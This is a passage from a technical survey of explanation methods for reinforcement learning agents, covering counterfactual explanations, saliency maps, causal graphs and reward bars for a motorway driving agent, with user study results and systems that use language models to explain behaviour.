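R is the number of actions in the sequence. F is small if the agent would likely take those actions itself. S is the share of simulated attempts after which the agent still doesn't choose a′. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part.

The experiment used a small grid world where the agent has to shoot a dragon and can chop down trees and walls that block its way. Of 153 people recruited, 121 passed the attention checks. Participants studied ten explained scenes for each of two agents, one that walked around walls to save costs and one that chopped through them to save time. They predicted the agents' actions in new scenes, then chose which agent would keep costs low and which would finish quickly.

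*ACTER* changes past actions instead of the state. After a motorway crash, it looks for changes to the last five actions that would have prevented the crash, preferring fewer and more recent changes. In its study, 60 people saw ten crashes. Half the participants saw the full counterfactual, and the rest were told only which action to change. Everyone then judged nine new crashes without explanations.

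| Task | Full counterfactual | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action (RACCER) | 76.2% | 70.9% with GANterfactual-RL states |
| Choose the agent with a given preference (RACCER) | 53.2% | 58.6% with GANterfactual-RL states |
| Find the action to change (ACTER) | 42.6% | 42.2% when told only which action |
| Prevent the crash (ACTER) | 17.0% | 18.5% when told only which action |

Only the difference in predicting the next action was significant (p = 0.0185). On that task, RACCER did better than a method designed for images, but neither study had a group without explanations. Guessing between the two agents would be right 50% of the time, so people with RACCER learned little about the agents' preferences. They could see when an agent would chop, but not how it weighed the cost of chopping against the time saved.

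In the crash study, people who saw the full counterfactual were significantly more confident (p = 0.034) but no more accurate. They probably didn't know why the replacement worked. Moving right instead of accelerating prevents a crash only if there is a gap on the right, and a person who doesn't know this can't apply the lesson to the next crash. *ACTER* suggests that counterfactuals alone may not be enough for non-experts in such a complex task, and proposes combining them with other explanations.

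### A saliency map where the paths part

Amitai and colleagues didn't specify how to add saliency maps or action graphs to COViz. Three combinations are possible on the motorway, and no published user study appears to have tested any of them.

Take the car behind the slower vehicle again. It moves right, with a Q-value of 71, and a video shows what would have happened if it had accelerated, with a Q-value of 65. Both paths start from the same state, so a saliency map of that state could show which vehicles made the agent prefer one path to the other. A map of the Q-value for moving right wouldn't do, because the slower vehicle can score zero on it. A better score would measure how much each object o changes the gap between the chosen action a and the alternative b:

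G_o = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] − [Q(s_o, a) − Q(s_o, b)]

Here s_o is the state without the object. In the earlier example, removing the slower vehicle raised the value of accelerating to 74 and left moving right at 71, so the gap fell from 6 to −3 and the vehicle scores 9. If removing a car in the right-most lane raised the value of moving right to 73, the gap would grow to 8 and that car would score −2, meaning that it counted against the lane change. SARFA compares the chosen action with all the others, while this score compares only the two actions in the video.

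With this map, a user could also see what in the traffic made the agent prefer this path. Making the map requires an agent that supplies Q-values for both actions and a simulator that can return to a saved state and remove a vehicle. Removing the slower vehicle in the simulator can then test the map. If the car accelerates, the altered scene is a counterfactual state as well.

Such a map might help people diagnose crashes, since they would know which vehicle to look for next time. Like SARFA, it couldn't mark an empty space such as a gap in the traffic, but placing a vehicle there and recalculating the Q-values would solve that. The map also covers only the moment of the decision, which is harder to fix. If the paths differ because a lorry comes into view three seconds later, a map of the first frame can't show the lorry. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*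 criticizes saliency maps for ignoring the agent's plan, its goal and outside events.

### Causes for each step of a path

An action influence graph could explain what happens after the factual and counterfactual paths diverge by showing how the events from the simulator are linked.

For the motorway, the variables might be the car's speed, its lane and the gap ahead, with the rewards and the crash penalty as end nodes. The alternative path could then carry these labels:

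| Action on the alternative path | Label |
|---|---|
| Faster | Speed rises, so the gap ahead shrinks |
| Slower | Speed falls, so the gap ahead stops shrinking and the speed reward drops |
| Idle | Not caused by the car: another vehicle has closed the gap on the right |
| Lane right | The car reaches the right-most lane and begins to earn that reward |

A user could now explain, step by step, how the first action led to the final result. After a crash, the labels might show that accelerating left too little room to brake, and people could apply that reason to other crashes.

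This combination needs a resettable simulator and a causal graph. The graph's fitted equations can be wrong, so the program should compare each label with the simulation and drop any that don't match. For example, a label that predicts a smaller gap would mislead viewers if the gap in the video grows. Explaining why the agent then brakes would need something like the decision tree in the distal model.

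A single pair of paths also mixes the effects of the action with luck. The other vehicle might have closed the gap in this run and left it open in most others. *ACTER* distinguishes two tests that would help. Repeating the scene with all other traffic behaving exactly as before shows what the action changed on this occasion. Repeating it many times with different traffic shows how often the action would make that change. On the motorway, the replacement actions that ACTER found prevented the crash in about 85% of the repeats with different traffic.

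### Reward bars at the ends of the graph

Reward bars could add the missing reward amounts to the end nodes of an action influence graph. If the graph and the bars use the same reward types, each bar can be drawn at the end node for its type.

In the earlier hypothetical comparison of the bars for moving right and accelerating, the +8 difference for the right-most lane would appear at the end of the chain that starts with "lane right", and the −5 for speed at the end of the chain through speed. A user could then see which consequence made up for the loss of speed. People lacked this kind of information when they tried to choose an agent by its preferences.

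The agent must have a separate output for each type of reward, and somebody must match those outputs to the graph. The agents in the COViz studies had no bar for collisions, so that node would have been empty. A bar also covers all future reward of its type, while the graph shows only some of the ways to earn it. Part of the +8 could come from a later visit to the right-most lane unrelated to this lane change.

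A video helps to separate these parts. For reward type c and a clip of seven steps,

Q_c(s, a) = E[R_{c,1} + γR_{c,2} + … + γ⁶R_{c,7} + γ⁷Q_c(s₇, a₇)]

where R_{c,t} is the reward of type c at step t, and a₇ is the action the agent would choose in the last state, s₇. The first seven terms cover the period of the clip, and the last covers what the agent expects afterwards. A display could draw each bar in two shades, so that viewers know which part of it they can expect to see happen.

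| Combination | What it needs | What a user could newly answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map at the parting | Resettable simulator, Q-values for both actions, removable vehicles | What in the traffic made the agent prefer this path? |
| Graph labels on both paths | Resettable simulator, causal graph | By which steps did the action lead to this result? |
| Reward bars at the end nodes | Causal graph, separate reward outputs, matching reward types | Which consequence outweighed the others? |

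A fair test would have to separate the effect of the added information from the effect of a fuller display. One control group could see the video with a saliency map from a network with random parameters, which looks similar but contains no information about the agent. A control group for the graph could see labels that only name each action, and one for the bars could see the same graph and bars side by side but unconnected. The test would also have to limit or record response times in all groups, because people shown saliency maps and reward bars in the tank game were slower and sometimes seemed overloaded.

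### When the parts disagree

A display that combines these explanations can contradict itself, because causal graphs and simulators describe the environment while reward bars show the rewards the agent predicts. For example, the tank agent overestimates how much attacking an enemy will harm allies, but a correct causal graph of that game would have no arrow from attacking an enemy to harming an ally. A user who saw this graph beside the agent's reward bars might think that one of them was broken.

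If the bars and the graph conflicted, the bars would still accurately explain the agent's choice, while the graph would accurately show what was likely to happen. The conflict reveals a fault in the agent, so the display should make it visible by labeling the bars as expectations and pointing out large differences between them and the simulated results.

A video may also not match the bars even when nothing is wrong. In the labelled path above, the car enters the right-most lane three steps later than if it had moved right at once. At 8 per step and with γ at 0.9, the delay loses the car 8 + 7.2 + 6.5, or about 21.7, in reward, yet the bars differ by only 8. The bars are averages over many ways the traffic could develop, and the video shows one of them. Showing the average result of many simulated runs beside the video would make this clear.

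Saliency maps can conflict with counterfactuals too. Atrey and colleagues found that brightness on a map was a poor guide to what happened when they changed the game. If removing a vehicle that is bright on the map doesn't stop the car from moving right, the vehicle affects the Q-values but didn't determine the action. A program can check for this before it shows the map. It can also run the agent on every generated counterfactual state and discard those that don't produce the predicted action.

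Agreement between a saliency map and a counterfactual isn't always reassuring. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) uses a saliency map to find the most influential pixels across the agent's recent frames. A generative network then produces a counterfactual state with its changes centred on those areas. This should avoid irrelevant changes, but the counterfactual can't easily reveal errors in the map. If the map misses a slower vehicle that influenced the agent, the network has little chance to remove it.

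### Combinations that researchers have built

SAFE-RL, designed for automated driving, is the most direct existing combination of saliency maps and counterfactual states. The display in the Space Invaders study was a simpler combination, because its highlights work much like a saliency map. However, they mark what the generative network changed, not what the agent relies on, so they can include drawing errors such as a second submarine in Seaquest. When Olson and colleagues asked which part of the display people had used, "mostly highlights" was the most common answer for the generated states (34%). But neither the highlights nor the changed picture was enough for every scene. In a climbing game where the whole building scrolls, the changed picture was easier to understand than the highlights.

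Newer systems use a language model to choose explanations or put them into words. In a test of *TalkToAgent* with 90 example questions, the best model picked the right kind of explanation 97.5% of the time, and the smallest one did so at least 85% of the time. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so real users' questions might be harder to classify.

The system's counterfactuals can be more general than one different action. A user can ask for more cautious behaviour, for example, and the program then smooths the agent's actions:

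new actionₜ = new actionₜ₋₁ + α(original actionₜ − new actionₜ₋₁)

With α at 0.3, if the agent would switch a pump straight from 2 volts to 4, the pump moves only to 2.6 volts. The program can then compare the rewards of the two paths type by type, which is close to COViz with reward bars. But it calculates these rewards by simulating the future, so the agent needs no retraining. The rewards show what the agent would receive, not what it expects, so they would not reveal a fault like the tank agent's exaggerated fear. The system needs a simulator and the code of the reward function. It was tested on a set of connected water tanks, without a user study.

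*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the motorway combinations. Its system, AXIS, lets a language model query a driving simulator for up to ten rounds. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, make a vehicle act differently or look up what a vehicle was doing. It receives the resulting movements and the separate parts of the reward, then writes an explanation. In one scene, a car changed lanes to the left. In simulation, the car stayed in its lane when another vehicle didn't merge in front of it or was removed, so the model named the merging vehicle as the cause. The written explanation thus does much of what a saliency map and a counterfactual video would do together, though the cars in these tests followed planning algorithms, not learned policies.

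Another language model judged the explanations in ten scenes. Its correctness ratings rose for all five models that used the simulator, in one case from 3.59 to 4.23 out of 5. Its accuracy at predicting the car's goal rose for four of the five models. Its accuracy at predicting the next action rose for two and fell for three, and most of these changes are small compared with their margins of error. Gyevnár and colleagues used the judge's ratings to select the best explanation from all the rounds, while each model without the simulator had only one attempt. This would raise the ratings even if questioning the simulator added nothing. The models sometimes based an explanation only on the latest simulation, such as one that removed an irrelevant vehicle.

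*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) reports a related user study in AI planning, without reinforcement learning. A separate program calculated which goals conflict, and language models only interpreted questions and selected and worded the answers. The 131 participants planned a family's afternoon, either in conversation with this system or with fixed questions and answers. The conversation group rated its explanations as significantly more helpful, but its plans scored only slightly higher (20.8 points against 20.5, out of a possible 27). The system interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, but Fouilhé and colleagues didn't measure whether its summaries were accurate.

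That gap is serious because a language model can make conflicting explanations sound consistent, and its fluent text can be wrong, as it often was in the Crafter benchmark. For the motorway, a language model could choose which display to open and describe it, while the simulator and the agent's own outputs supply every number and event. Users may also need help thinking of questions. Fouilhé and colleagues saw people struggle with this in a pilot study, so they added suggested questions, and participants took 62% of their questions from these.
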